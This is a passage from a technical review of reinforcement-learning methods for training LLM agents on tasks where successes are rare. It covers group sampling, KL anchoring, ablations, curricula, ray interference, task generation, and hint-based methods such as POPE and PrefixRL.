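A training run needs many such groups. The AppWorld run used 259,200 attempts and took 42 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 37 seconds of one GPU's time per attempt. At $10.79 each, the same number of attempts would cost about $2.8 million. That price comes from larger models and probably overstates the cost for a 14-billion-parameter model, but whether this approach is affordable still depends heavily on attempts being short and cheap.

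The rule also requires at least one success in the pilot run, because otherwise the estimate of p_min is zero and the formula gives no finite group size. A hundred failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate anywhere from zero to almost 3%.

In AppWorld, the untrained model solved 58.9% of the Test-Normal tasks at least once in four attempts, and groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten steps of training. The experiment therefore supports heavy sampling when a model already succeeds fairly often, but it provides no evidence about tasks with a success rate of one in a thousand.

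### Policy drift

With only 90 training tasks, the model returned to each of them 90 times. Pu and colleagues warn that such repetition causes *policy drift*, in which the attempts a policy actually produces move away from the ones the training method assumes. They made three changes to the training loop to prevent it:

- **A penalty for leaving the base model.** Rewarding the same successful patterns again and again lowers entropy, so later attempts become more alike. The *KL anchor*, GRPO's optional penalty for drifting from a reference model, counteracts this by pulling the policy back towards the original model.
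- **One update per batch.** Developers often split a batch of attempts into several updates to save computing time. After the first update, the remaining attempts come from an outdated policy. CANOPY makes a single update from the whole batch, which keeps training strictly on-policy.
- **Equal weight for every token.** If the loss is first averaged within each trajectory, a token in a long trajectory counts for less than one in a short trajectory. Long trajectories often include recoveries from mistakes, so CANOPY averages over all the agent's tokens in the batch instead.

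Runs with and without the KL anchor progressed almost identically for the first half of training. After about step 70, entropy collapsed in the run without it, ending at 0.038, and the score on the development tasks levelled off at 81.6%. With the anchor, entropy ended at 0.217 and the score reached 87.3%.

Penalising a policy for moving away from the base model does not always protect rare successes. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six. Simple policy-gradient training makes that response extremely unlikely, even as the average reward rises. A strong penalty would prevent this, but it would also prevent the policy from improving much. A weak penalty pulls the policy back only after the best response has almost vanished. Their remedy is to keep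 the penalty strong but repeatedly reset its reference model to the latest policy, which limits the change in each stage of training but not the total change.

This construction has a single task, so it must include responses that earn partial reward. If rewards were only 0 or 1, the average reward would equal the success rate and could not rise while the success rate fell. With many tasks, the average can rise while successes on a few hard tasks disappear, even with rewards of only 0 or 1.

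### What the ablations establish

Pu and colleagues retrained the AppWorld agent several times, changing one part of the protocol each time. The scores are for Test-Normal with the 50-turn limit:

| Change | Success rate | Entropy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 0.217 |
| Loss averaged within each trajectory first | 74.1% | 0.140 |
| Hardest training tasks removed | 73.5% | 0.093 |
| No KL anchor | 72.5% | 0.038 |
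| Groups of 8 instead of 32 | 63.1% | 0.156 |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1% | 0.036 |

Giving partial credit for each passed test, by contrast, changed the score by less than two points.

The result for groups of eight is weaker evidence for larger groups than it looks, because both runs had 90 steps and so the run with smaller groups made only a quarter as many attempts. It might have caught up with four times as many steps. Pu and colleagues call testing this the most important open check on their central claim.

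The training results give another reason to doubt that missing successes explain the gap. By the end, the agent with groups of eight succeeded in 93% of its attempts at the training tasks, so few of those tasks can still have lacked a success. Its main weakness was on new tasks, which suggests that the extra attempts helped the larger-group agent generalise as well as find its first successes.

The drop from making two updates per batch is also hard to interpret, because this change doubled the number of updates and halved the number of attempts behind each one. Outdated samples may not have caused the drop. Pu and colleagues also trained each variant only once. They estimate a standard error of about half a point from chance in the test attempts, but this excludes differences between training runs. The two drops of more than 16 points are probably real, but those of five to seven points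 are less certain.

Removing the hardest tasks lowered CANOPY's score, although LOOP, an earlier method introduced in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025), had left them out as harmful. LOOP used groups of at most eight attempts and rewarded the share of tests passed. Its 32-billion-parameter model reached 72.6% on Test-Normal and 47.2% on Test-Challenge. Pu and colleagues suggest that LOOP's small groups could explain the difference, but the two projects also used different models and rewards. A direct test would train with groups of eight, with and without the hardest tasks, but the CANOPY ablations do not include one.

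### Making individual tokens more random

If a developer cannot run more attempts, making them more varied might help. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this in mathematics before introducing their own method, which guides the model with partial solutions. They used a 4-billion-parameter model and problems that it almost never solved, even with up to 128 long attempts. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model eventually earned some reward on about 6% of these problems.

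They first added a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts stayed close to that of ordinary training. Entropy rose out of control early in training, and the model never recovered.

Qu and colleagues next loosened GRPO's clipping rule, which can limit how much the model learns from a rare success. This did not make more problems solvable, and it increased entropy. They explain that a single step toward a rare solution is too small for the model to learn the solution, but large enough to weaken its previous preferences. Many such steps make its output increasingly random.

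More randomness can also make long tasks harder. If it raised the chance of a fatal mistake from 1% to 3% per step, the success rate on a 100-step task would fall from 37% to 5%. An agent needs enough randomness to try different approaches, but it still has to carry them out accurately.

Finally, Qu and colleagues trained the model to maximise pass@k instead of the success rate of a single attempt. The direction of this update is

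∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

With k = 8, the factor in front of ∇p is about 0.06 for a problem with a 50% success rate and 7.9 for one with a 0.1% rate, so the objective gives the harder problem about 127 times as much weight. But the program still has to estimate ∇p from sampled attempts, and a group without a success provides no estimate to multiply. In the experiments, larger values of k made the results worse. Qu and colleagues conclude that the objective mainly keeps a model from concentrating too narrowly on problems it can already solve.

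All three tests used one small model on mathematics, so they do not rule out benefits for agents. But they suggest that random variation alone is unlikely to fix training when almost no attempts succeed.

### Varying the strategy

Two attempts can contain different tokens and still do the same thing. An agent operating a phone might tap several points on the same button. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, therefore vary what the agent intends to do, in three ways:

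1. Before each action, the agent writes a short strategy in plain language, and then chooses an action that follows it.
2. The sampling program uses a high *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, for the strategy and a lower one for everything else. The plans vary widely, but the agent still carries them out carefully.
3. Some attempts begin with strategies from earlier attempts at the same task. After a failure, the prompt asks the agent to criticise the old strategy and write a new one. After a success, it asks for a different strategy inspired by the one that worked.

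In one task, a phone agent had to create a text file in a note-taking app. It needed to open a menu to change the file extension from ".md" to ".txt", but it kept trying to edit the name. In sixteen ordinary samples, the agent tapped slightly different points on the extension text. With varied strategies, it tapped several parts of the dialogue box, including the menu it needed.

Szot and colleagues trained small models in four environments and tested them on new tasks. The program supplied no earlier strategies during these tests.

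| Environment | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with varied strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone control | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Simulated household tasks | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Easy AppWorld tasks | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

In the programming experiments, the untrained model made 2,048 attempts at each of 606 training problems and solved 69% of the problems at least once. The agent trained with varied strategies reached an average success rate of 73%, compared with 64% for the best rival training method. It must therefore have learned to solve roughly two dozen problems that the untrained model had failed in all 2,048 attempts. The untrained model's success rate on each of those problems was probably below 0.15%.

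This advantage came partly from extra information, not only from more varied sampling. In the programming tasks, the prompt for a new strategy included failed tests and error messages from the previous attempt. Szot and colleagues removed each kind of reflection separately and found that reflecting on failed strategies helped more than reflecting on successful ones. Reflection can therefore extract something useful from a group in which every attempt fails, provided the environment returns useful feedback.

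The method also depends on whether the model can think of good strategies. It helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but a model with 600 million parameters still scored close to zero. Writing a strategy before every action also makes each attempt use more computation.

### Whether training goes beyond the base model

These results bear on a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics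 test, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead of the trained version at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a model has success rates of 40% and 2% on two problems, and training changes them to 90% and 0%. The average success rate rises from 21% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model could solve only one.

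Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound line of reasoning for 24 of 25. Falling entropy explains only part of the result, since a gap remained after the trained model's temperature was raised until its entropy matched the original's. Using groups of 32 attempts instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the untrained model still overtook the trained one. A KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This is hard to reconcile with the benefit of the anchor in CANOPY, though the two experiments differed in their tasks, models and penalty strengths.

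Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve above that of the untrained model. This fits the idea that the boundary arises when a model learns only from its own attempts. Yue and colleagues did not test agents, but they suggest that interacting with an environment over many turns might provide the new experience their models lacked.

Pu and colleagues present CANOPY as evidence that training adds abilities that resampling cannot reach. In its leaderboard submission, their trained agent solved 86.9% of Test-Normal with one attempt per task, while the untrained model solved 58.9% with four. Four attempts are far too few to support that conclusion. A model with a 10% success rate on a task would still fail all four attempts 66% of the time, and in the experiments of Yue and colleagues, untrained models needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up with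 trained ones.

Szot and colleagues offer better evidence, since they kept sampling the untrained model until doubling the number of attempts solved no further tasks. The share of tasks solved by then served as a ceiling. Their trained agent's average success rate exceeded this ceiling in programming and household tasks. It did not in phone control and AppWorld, although the agent could exceed the ceiling there when it was also given many attempts. Ordinary GRPO never exceeded the ceiling with a single attempt in any of the four environments. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that controlling the order of difficulty in training is another way to get past the untrained model's limit.

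Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a task from 0.1% to 50%. By a test that allows thousands of attempts, the model could already solve the task before training. But for a developer who can run only ten attempts, training turns almost certain failure into almost certain success. Hou and colleagues' software agent, which went from solving 0.2% of its hardest tasks to 6.4%, improved in this practical sense, whether or not it could already have solved those tasks with enough attempts.

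### Coverage and lower bounds

Theorists express the same question in terms of *coverage*, or how much probability a base model gives to good responses. This differs from signal coverage, which is a property of a group of attempts. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the best. For methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary", citing Yue and colleagues, so their theorem does not settle the dispute about training.

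Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a limit that does apply to training. Let π_ref be the base model and π* the best policy, taking into account a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model. The coverage coefficient C is the largest value of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over all tasks x and responses y. Up to constant factors, the number of responses that any algorithm in their framework has to sample is at least

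min(C, e^(R/β))

where R is the largest possible reward. The second term matters when the penalty is strong, because the best policy then stays close to the base model and is easier to find.

With rewards of 0 and 1 and a negligible penalty, one optimal policy for a single task keeps the base model's successful responses in their original proportions and drops the failures. Each success then becomes 1/p times as likely, so C = 1/p, the average number of attempts the base model needs to produce one success.

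The limit applies to the number of responses an algorithm generates, not the number it has to check. Foster and colleagues note that some algorithms need few checks even when coverage is poor, because they choose carefully which responses to check. That helps when checking takes more resources than generating, as with human reviewers. For an agent that runs for an hour before its tests start, generating the attempt usually takes more resources than checking it.

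The framework and the guarantee are narrower than real training. The proof covers a simplified type of model, comparable to one in which training changes only the last layer, and describes the worst case. Real tasks often share skills, so success on one can raise the success rate on another. An agent can also use error messages to find an approach it would otherwise rarely have tried. Szot and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the theorem.

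Rewarding only outcomes can increase the number of attempts an agent needs. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, the number of outcome rewards a learner must request grows exponentially with the length of the response. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that when a limited range of experience is enough to evaluate every policy, learning from outcomes takes more attempts than learning from rewards at every step, but only by a factor roughly proportional to the number of steps. It also constructs problems in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts.

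Foster and colleagues show that exploring one step at a time can reduce the number of samples needed. Under further assumptions, including the ability to return to an intermediate point, that number depends on coverage at each step rather than of the complete response. The earlier agent, with a 50% chance of success at each of 20 steps, would almost never complete the whole task. If a method could return to any step and recognise the right action, it would need only a few tries at each one.

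## Adding easier tasks

Training on easier tasks first can spare an agent from having to solve a hard one by chance. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, an agent with a 50% chance of success at each step would need about 131,000 groups of eight attempts to find one success. With only five such steps, it would succeed about 3% of the time and need four or five groups. If training on five-step tasks raised its reliability to 90% per step, it would succeed at the 20-step task about 12% of the time, and nearly two thirds of its groups would contain at least one success.

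A training programme built on this idea is called a *curriculum*. The calculation assumes that the short task has the same kind of steps as the long one, so practice on one improves performance on the other. Experiments with easier tasks have had conflicting results, and whether this assumption held may explain much of the conflict.

Developers build curricula in several ways:

- *Mixing* puts easy and hard tasks in the same training set from the start.
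- *Staged ordering* begins with easy tasks and introduces harder ones later.
- *Selection by success rate* tracks how often the current policy solves each task and favours tasks that it solves only some of the time.
- *Task generation* creates new tasks during training, often as variants of tasks the agent has failed.

Selection can only use tasks the developer already has. Dynamic sampling, a simple form of selection, leaves out the hard tasks until the agent starts to solve them. *Role-Agent* (2026) selects tasks by the type of mistake. A language model searches past failures for tasks that need the same skill as the agent's current failures, and the agent trains on those tasks again.

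In *Beyond Policy Optimization*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short solutions before long ones. A stronger model wrote the solutions, along with new tasks in simulated housework, science experiments and shopping. The smaller model's average success rate rose from 80.6% to 85.2%, but by less than two percentage points on each of the two sets of unfamiliar tasks. The new examples may have caused the gain regardless of their order. The model also learned by imitating finished solutions, so it never had to find a successful solution by itself.

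### The star-graph experiment

The clearest evidence that easier tasks can start learning when a model has no successes comes from a toy problem without tools. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to find paths through *star graphs*. A star graph has a central point with several branches, each a chain of numbered points. The prompt lists the connections and names the centre and the end of one branch, and the model has to write out the path between them. It can follow a branch to its end and, if that is the wrong end, go back to the centre and try the next branch.

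In the hardest version, Degree-10-Path-10, the centre has ten branches and each path has ten points. The model never solved it. Picking a branch at random and following it correctly would have succeeded one time in ten, so the model apparently could not follow even one branch reliably.

Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods on these graphs, and all four ended with a success rate of zero:

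- Dr. GRPO, the variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, compared five attempts at each graph. All of them failed, so there was no gradient.
- VinePPO scores each reasoning step by continuing the attempt several times from before and after it. None of the continuations succeeded, so every step scored zero.
- Rewarding Progress has a different model write the continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh used models that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, and at least half of the steps then received a nonzero score. But the model in training often ended up repeating characters or words. They suspect that the other models' way of solving the problem was too unlike its own.
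- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards a model for getting at least one of N attempts right. Its large penalties for failure made training unstable. A stronger penalty for leaving the original model restored stability, but the model still did not learn.

Some of these methods had no official code, so Prakash and Buvanesh wrote their own, and a bug could have caused a failure. However, all four methods worked on Degree-3-Path-3 graphs, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

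They then replaced half of the training set with smaller Degree-5-Path-5 graphs and kept the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, and the reward the same. This time the model learned to solve the hard graphs, with an accuracy of about 85%. A model trained only on the smaller graphs solved about 65% of the hard ones, so what it learned must have carried over directly.

Two other kinds of easy graph did not help. When Degree-2-Path-5 graphs made up half of the training set, the average reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. In its written reasoning, it often checked two branches and then committed to an answer, which works only if there are two branches. The reward levelled off at the same value with Degree-5-Path-2 graphs. Their paths are so short that the model could look up the answer in the list of connections, and it showed no sign of learning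 to turn back from a wrong branch. Only the Degree-5-Path-5 graphs required the model both to follow long branches and to search several of them.

A developer may not know in advance which easy tasks will help. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore mixed all four kinds of graph in equal shares, and the model learned to solve them all. They recommend including every available level of difficulty.

Prakash and Buvanesh explain the result in terms of skills. At first the model has to find a correct path token by token. Once it can follow a branch without mistakes, it only has to choose the right branch, and a random choice succeeds 10% of the time. At that rate, about 41% of groups of five attempts would contain both a success and a failure. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment used one small model and one puzzle. They leave open whether the result applies to mathematics or programming.

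### A mathematics experiment with the opposite result

Qu and colleagues also tested whether easy mathematics problems could help their model learn hard ones that it still could not solve with more random sampling. They trained it on 256 hard problems, either alone or mixed with easier ones. The first mixture added 256 easy problems that the model solved about 30% of the time.

| Training problems | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt |
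|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |

Adding the easy problems improved the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition closer to them in difficulty. But the model did worse on the hard problems than when it trained on those alone.

Part of the reason may be that the model practised less on the hard problems. Qu and colleagues list a single reinforcement-learning setup, with 1,000 steps and a fixed batch size. If every run used it, the hard problems received half of the attempts in the first mixture and about a fifth in the second. But less practice alone does not easily explain the shape of the learning curve, because it should have slowed progress from the beginning. Instead, with easy problems in the mixture, the share of hard problems solved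 within 32 attempts rose faster at first, then levelled off while the model trained only on hard problems kept improving.

### Ray interference

Qu and colleagues attribute the plateau to *ray interference*, an effect that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues identified in reinforcement learning in *Ray Interference* (2019), before it was applied to language models. It occurs only when learning one task makes the policy worse at another and the policy learns more slowly from tasks at which it rarely succeeds.

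The simplest example has two situations and two possible actions, A and B. A is right in the first situation and B in the second. The policy has a separate setting for each situation, plus a shared setting that makes A or B more likely in both. When the policy earns a reward for choosing A in the first situation, the update also shifts the shared setting toward A, which makes a mistake in the second situation more likely.

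Suppose the policy is already better at the first situation. Let e = p(1 − p) for this easier situation and h = p(1 − p) for the harder one, where p is the success rate in each. With exact gradients and very small updates, the success rate in the harder situation changes at the rate

dp_hard/dt = 2h² − h·e

The first term comes from the policy's successes in the harder situation, and the second from interference. If the policy succeeds 50% of the time in the easier situation, its success rate in the harder one falls whenever that rate is below about 15%. The rate starts to rise only when the policy has nearly mastered the easier situation and e is close to zero. By then p_hard may be so small that 2h² is tiny too, and progress almost stops. In experiments with eight situations, Schaul and colleagues found that each plateau took exponentially longer to overcome than the last.

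Supervised training on the right answers does not depend on the policy's own successes. In this example, it produced no plateaus, even though the two situations still interfered with each other.

The shared setting can also help. If A were the right action in both situations, the second term would be +h·e instead of −h·e. With success rates of 50% and 0.1%, the policy would improve in the harder situation about 126 times as fast as if it practised only that situation. The same mechanism can therefore produce either the improvement in the star-graph experiment or the plateau in mathematics, depending on whether the easy tasks change the policy in a way that helps with the hard ones.

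Qu and colleagues also tested for interference between just two problems, one hard and one easy. When the easy problem was unrelated to the hard one, the model learned the hard one much more slowly than when trained on it alone. Their accounts of the effect of a related easy problem conflict: according to the main text, it slightly sped up learning of the hard problem, but according to a figure caption, it made learning slower than training on the hard problem alone. They measured relatedness by comparing numerical representations of the problems' wording, and two problems with similar wording can still need different methods.

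### What could reconcile the two results

In the star-graph experiment, the easy tasks that helped required the same whole procedure as the hard ones, on a smaller scale. An easy mathematics problem may involve different theorems and techniques from a hard one, so learning to solve it more reliably may teach little that the hard one requires. The star-graph experiment itself provides the best support for this explanation. All three kinds of easy graph belonged to the same puzzle, and the model learned to solve them all, but only the kind that required both long paths and a search through several branches helped with the hard graphs.

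Training on hard tasks alone also gave different results in the two experiments. It achieved nothing on the graphs, so adding easy graphs could not make the result worse. In mathematics, it raised the success rate on hard problems from 0.6% to 13.6%, so time spent on easy problems took away from practice that was already working. The mixture with 256 easy problems still beat the untrained model on the hard ones, but reached only 8.2%. Easy tasks therefore seem most useful when the hard ones produce no signal at all, and less useful once the agent has begun to solve the hard ones.

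This makes the advice to include every available task riskier than it looked in the star-graph experiment. There, the model learned even though three quarters of the final mixture consisted of easier graphs and two of the three easier kinds were useless by themselves. In mathematics, the largest set of easy problems led to the lowest first-attempt success rate on hard problems. A more direct test would simplify each hard mathematics problem while keeping the method needed to solve it, and compare these versions with unrelated problems of equal difficulty, giving each kind the same number of attempts.

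### Mixed difficulty in travel planning

For agents that use tools, Wu and colleagues compared training sets of different difficulty on TravelPlanner, where harder requests have more requirements. Each set contained 1,000 requests, and the mixed set had easy, medium and hard ones in the ratio 4:3:3. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 12.2% of the test tasks after a warm start.

| Training requests | All commonsense rules met | All traveller's demands met | Successful plans |
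|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 79.7% | 46.9% | 45.3% |
| Medium | 69.2% | 49.0% | 41.1% |
| Hard | 48.4% | 47.2% | 25.9% |
| Mixed | 83.0% | 51.0% | 49.9% |

Training only on hard requests more than doubled the agent's success rate, from 12.2% to 25.9%, but was much less effective than the alternatives. The agent still learned, although Wu and colleagues describe the result as a catastrophic collapse, which they attribute to the rarity of successes.

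The weakness was also confined to the commonsense rules that apply to every request, such as not repeating a restaurant. After training on hard requests, the agent was far worse at following these rules than after training on easy ones, but it met all of the traveller's demands about as often. An easy request lets the agent practise the rules without also having to satisfy a long list of demands. This fits the idea that easy tasks help when they exercise a skill that the hard ones need.

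Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about rare successes. All four runs used a staged reward that gave partial credit early in training, so even the agent trained on hard requests did not depend on complete successes at first. The test set also mixed all three difficulty levels in roughly equal numbers, and the scores combine them. The agent trained on easy requests must have solved some harder ones, since it succeeded on more than a third of the test, but the results do not show how well any agent did on the hard requests alone.

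### Generating tasks from failures

If the available tasks are all too easy or too hard, a developer can generate new ones. WebRL, a 2024 framework for training agents to use websites, generated them from instructions that its agent had failed to carry out. *AutoGLM* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a 9-billion-parameter model that reached a success rate of 22.4% on a set of simulated websites after training on about 1,000 demonstrations. The developers then had no more instructions or demonstrations to train it on. WebRL rewrote failed instructions to make them simpler or more complicated, filtered the results with a critic, and gave the agent those that passed in the next phase of training. It also limited how far each update could move the policy, and replayed selected earlier experience.

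The finished AutoGLM system succeeded on 55.2% of 165 test tasks, compared with 18.2% for GPT-4o. It also separated planning from locating the right button on the screen, so this score doesn't show how much the generated tasks helped.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, provide a more controlled test. Their agents handle customer-service requests for a bank, a shop and an airline, with a language model playing the customer. The method generates different tasks depending on how the agent has done so far:

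- If every attempt in a group succeeds, it creates a harder task that depends on the same rule.
- If at least two full groups contain no success, a language model looks for the step at which the agent fails, and the method creates an easier task around that step.
- If the agent succeeds only some of the time, the method groups its failures by type of mistake and creates new tasks in which the same mistakes are possible.

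It also creates some tasks about rules that no existing task covers and favours the kinds of new task that have recently produced groups with both successes and failures.

In one task, a customer asked the bank to unlock a debit card after entering the wrong PIN too many times. The agent had to refuse, close the card and order a replacement, but it wrongly told the customer that fast delivery and a premium design were free. The easier version asked only for the replacement card. Once the agent could handle that, it moved on to harder versions that gradually approached the original request.

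In banking, a 27-billion-parameter agent that had first trained on examples succeeded 48.3% of the time. GRPO on the original tasks raised this to 55.8%, and adding generated tasks raised it to 60.8%. Adding generated tasks also beat GRPO on the original tasks alone by 2.5 points for a smaller banking model, 3.3 points in retail and 5.0 points in the airline domain. For every trained model, Wang, Lu and colleagues report the checkpoint that scored best on the test tasks, which probably makes all these scores somewhat too high.

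They also varied how they produced the banking tasks:

| Training tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original tasks only | 55.8% |
| Original and newly generated tasks | 60.8% |
| New tasks generated without examining the agent's failures | 55.8% |
| New tasks generated once, before training | 56.7% |
| New tasks generated only from partly solved tasks | 60.0% |
| 486 tasks written from the bank's policies, without the original tasks | 58.3% |

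New tasks helped only a little unless they addressed the agent's current mistakes. Tasks generated before training gradually became less useful. Late in training, 49.3% of the groups of attempts at those tasks had no successes, compared with 23.3% for tasks generated during training.

The experiment provides much weaker evidence that easier variants help an agent learn tasks it never solves. Using only partly solved tasks as a source gave 60.0%, so the easier variants, harder variants and unexplored rules together added less than a point. The agent trained on 14 easier variants in the first 45 steps, and for six of them it failed every attempt in the first group. Across the whole banking run, 21.5% of groups had no success, only slightly below the 22.2% with GRPO alone. The agent also began with a success rate of nearly 50%, whereas outcome-only training stalls when successes are rare.

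### Who supplies the easier tasks

A developer can set the difficulty of a star-graph task by changing two numbers. Travel-planning tasks take more work to create, but the process is still fairly easy to automate. Wu and colleagues picked places and dates from the database, checked that a valid trip existed, estimated a budget and had language models turn the result into a request. They produced more than 10,000 requests and controlled the difficulty by varying the number and type of demands.

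The tasks for the bank had to agree with 698 policy documents. Kimi K3, a stronger general model, searched the documents for the relevant rules, invented a customer with matching records, and wrote down the actions that a correct agent would take. A program then ran those actions to check that they worked, and a language model separately compared the task with the full rules. Of 114 attempts to create a task, 97 passed. The trained 27-billion-parameter agent did better at banking than Kimi K3, which scored 53.3%. Wang, Lu and colleagues point out that creating a task is easier than solving it, because the creator has the relevant rules in front of it while the agent has to find them during a conversation. The method still needs written rules, an environment that can start from any chosen state, and a model that understands the domain well enough to apply the rules.

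Many specialised tasks lack one or more of these. Reproducing a published experiment, for example, has no setting that makes it half as hard, so someone has to decide what to leave out. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that learn by acting in virtual and physical worlds, points out that a failure alone does not show whether a task is invalid or merely hard, and that a revised task may no longer have the same objective. If a task has faulty tests like those OpenAI found in its audits, an easier version could inherit them. Relabelling a failed run, as Ding did, avoids creating a task that the agent cannot solve, but it produces no successes at the original task.

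The earlier example of an undocumented software setting shows why it matters what an easier task leaves out. The agent has a 1% chance of guessing the setting and needs about 270 attempts per success. An easier task that omits the setting would produce many successes, but it would never teach the agent which setting to choose. A task that consists only of choosing the setting would still have a success rate of 1%, but each attempt would take one step instead of a hundred. Whoever writes that task has to know that the setting is the obstacle, so they could also give the agent a hint during training.

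## Giving hints and partial solutions during training

A developer who knows how to solve a task can start the agent partway through it, or give it a hint, so that some of its attempts succeed. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake makes the attempt fail. The agent succeeds in about 8% of its attempts. If the developer supplies the first 30 steps, the agent has only 20 left and succeeds in about 36%. When attempts are made in groups of eight, the share of groups with both a success and a failure rises from 47% to 97%.

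Nobody supplies those steps at test time, so the help is worthwhile only if the agent also gets better at the whole task. That can happen when the steps it practises resemble the ones it skips. If practice on the last 20 steps raised its reliability from 95% to 98% on every step, it would complete the whole task unaided 36% of the time. But practice with a hint that names the undocumented software setting improves only the other 99 steps, so the agent would still succeed in at most 1% of its attempts without the hint.

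### Starting near the goal

The idea is older than language-model agents. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace it in *Depth Before Breadth* to Carlos Florensa and colleagues, who in 2017 started simulated robots close to their goal and moved the start farther away as the robots improved. A year later, in *Backplay*, Cinjon Resnick and colleagues applied a similar method to games, moving the start backward along a recorded demonstration. Researchers call this a *reverse curriculum*.

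*DiscoDemo* (2026), a robotics paper, starts training near the end of each of 20 demonstrations and moves the starting point earlier when 9 of the last 10 attempts from it succeed. Once the robot can solve half of the demonstrations from the beginning, training switches to ordinary starting positions.

At each stage the agent has to discover only a few new steps, because it already knows how to complete the ones that follow. The earlier agent with a 50% chance at each of 20 steps would almost never succeed from the beginning, but it would succeed half the time if it started one step from the end. Once it completes that last step reliably, it can start one step earlier and again succeed about half the time.

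### POPE

The exploration methods that Qu and colleagues tried on hard mathematics problems did little, and easy problems got in the way. Their own method, POPE, uses existing solutions as guidance:

1. Take a hard problem and a solution from a person or another reliable source.
2. Try opening parts of the solution of different lengths, and find the shortest one with which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If none works, pick a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
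3. Put that opening in the prompt and instruct the model to study it and continue from where it ends.
4. Train on equal numbers of guided and unguided problems, rewarding only the final answer.

The model never trains to reproduce the opening, which is part of the prompt. It learns only from what it writes itself. These are its success rates on the hard problems without any guidance:

| Training problems | One attempt, ordinary training | One attempt, POPE | 16 attempts, ordinary training | 16 attempts, POPE |
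|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 15.5% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 14.3% | 23.8% | 38.9% |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 14.0% | 25.1% | 36.4% |

When training used only hard problems, guidance raised first-attempt accuracy by just two points, but the model could solve noticeably more problems within 16 attempts. Guidance helped more by preventing most of the damage from adding easy problems. The table covers problems from the training set, so it does not show how well the skill generalises. On HMMT 2025, a competition the model had not trained on, POPE raised first-attempt accuracy from 31.0% to 37.8% when training used only hard problems, and from 37.0% to 40.5% when it included 1,000 easy ones.

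The same solutions worked badly as examples to imitate. Fine-tuning on complete human solutions gave a first-attempt success rate of 2.0% on the hard problems, and fine-tuning on the openings followed by the model's own successful continuations gave 5.1%. Ordinary reinforcement learning without any solutions gave 13.6%.

Qu and colleagues suggest that guided practice transfers to unguided problems because it teaches the model to finish from a partly solved state. On an unguided problem, the model then only has to reach such a state by itself. They also point out that reasoning models often go back over earlier work, so a model given the opening of a solution may rework parts of it and practise on states it could plausibly reach without help.

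The researchers tested this explanation by telling the model not to repeat or paraphrase anything in the opening. The model then succeeded more often with guidance, but fewer problems became solvable without it. This fits the explanation, although the instruction may have changed the model's reasoning in other ways. The result also shows that a developer who tracks only success with guidance could choose the worse training method.

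### PrefixRL

In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the human solutions with the model's own rare successes. They used 1,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. Their method, PrefixRL, samples solutions to each problem until one is correct. It cuts that solution at three random points, between 40% and 80% of the way through, to make three easier versions of the problem. The model then trains on these versions and the original. As in POPE, the update leaves out the supplied part of the solution.

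With the same amount of computation, the trained model's accuracy on the original problems was 45 percentage points higher than with the best alternative, which fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions before reinforcement learning. For a second model with 4 billion parameters, the lead was 30 points. Both comparisons include the computation used to find the solutions. On AIME 2025, which was not in the training set, the larger model's score rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

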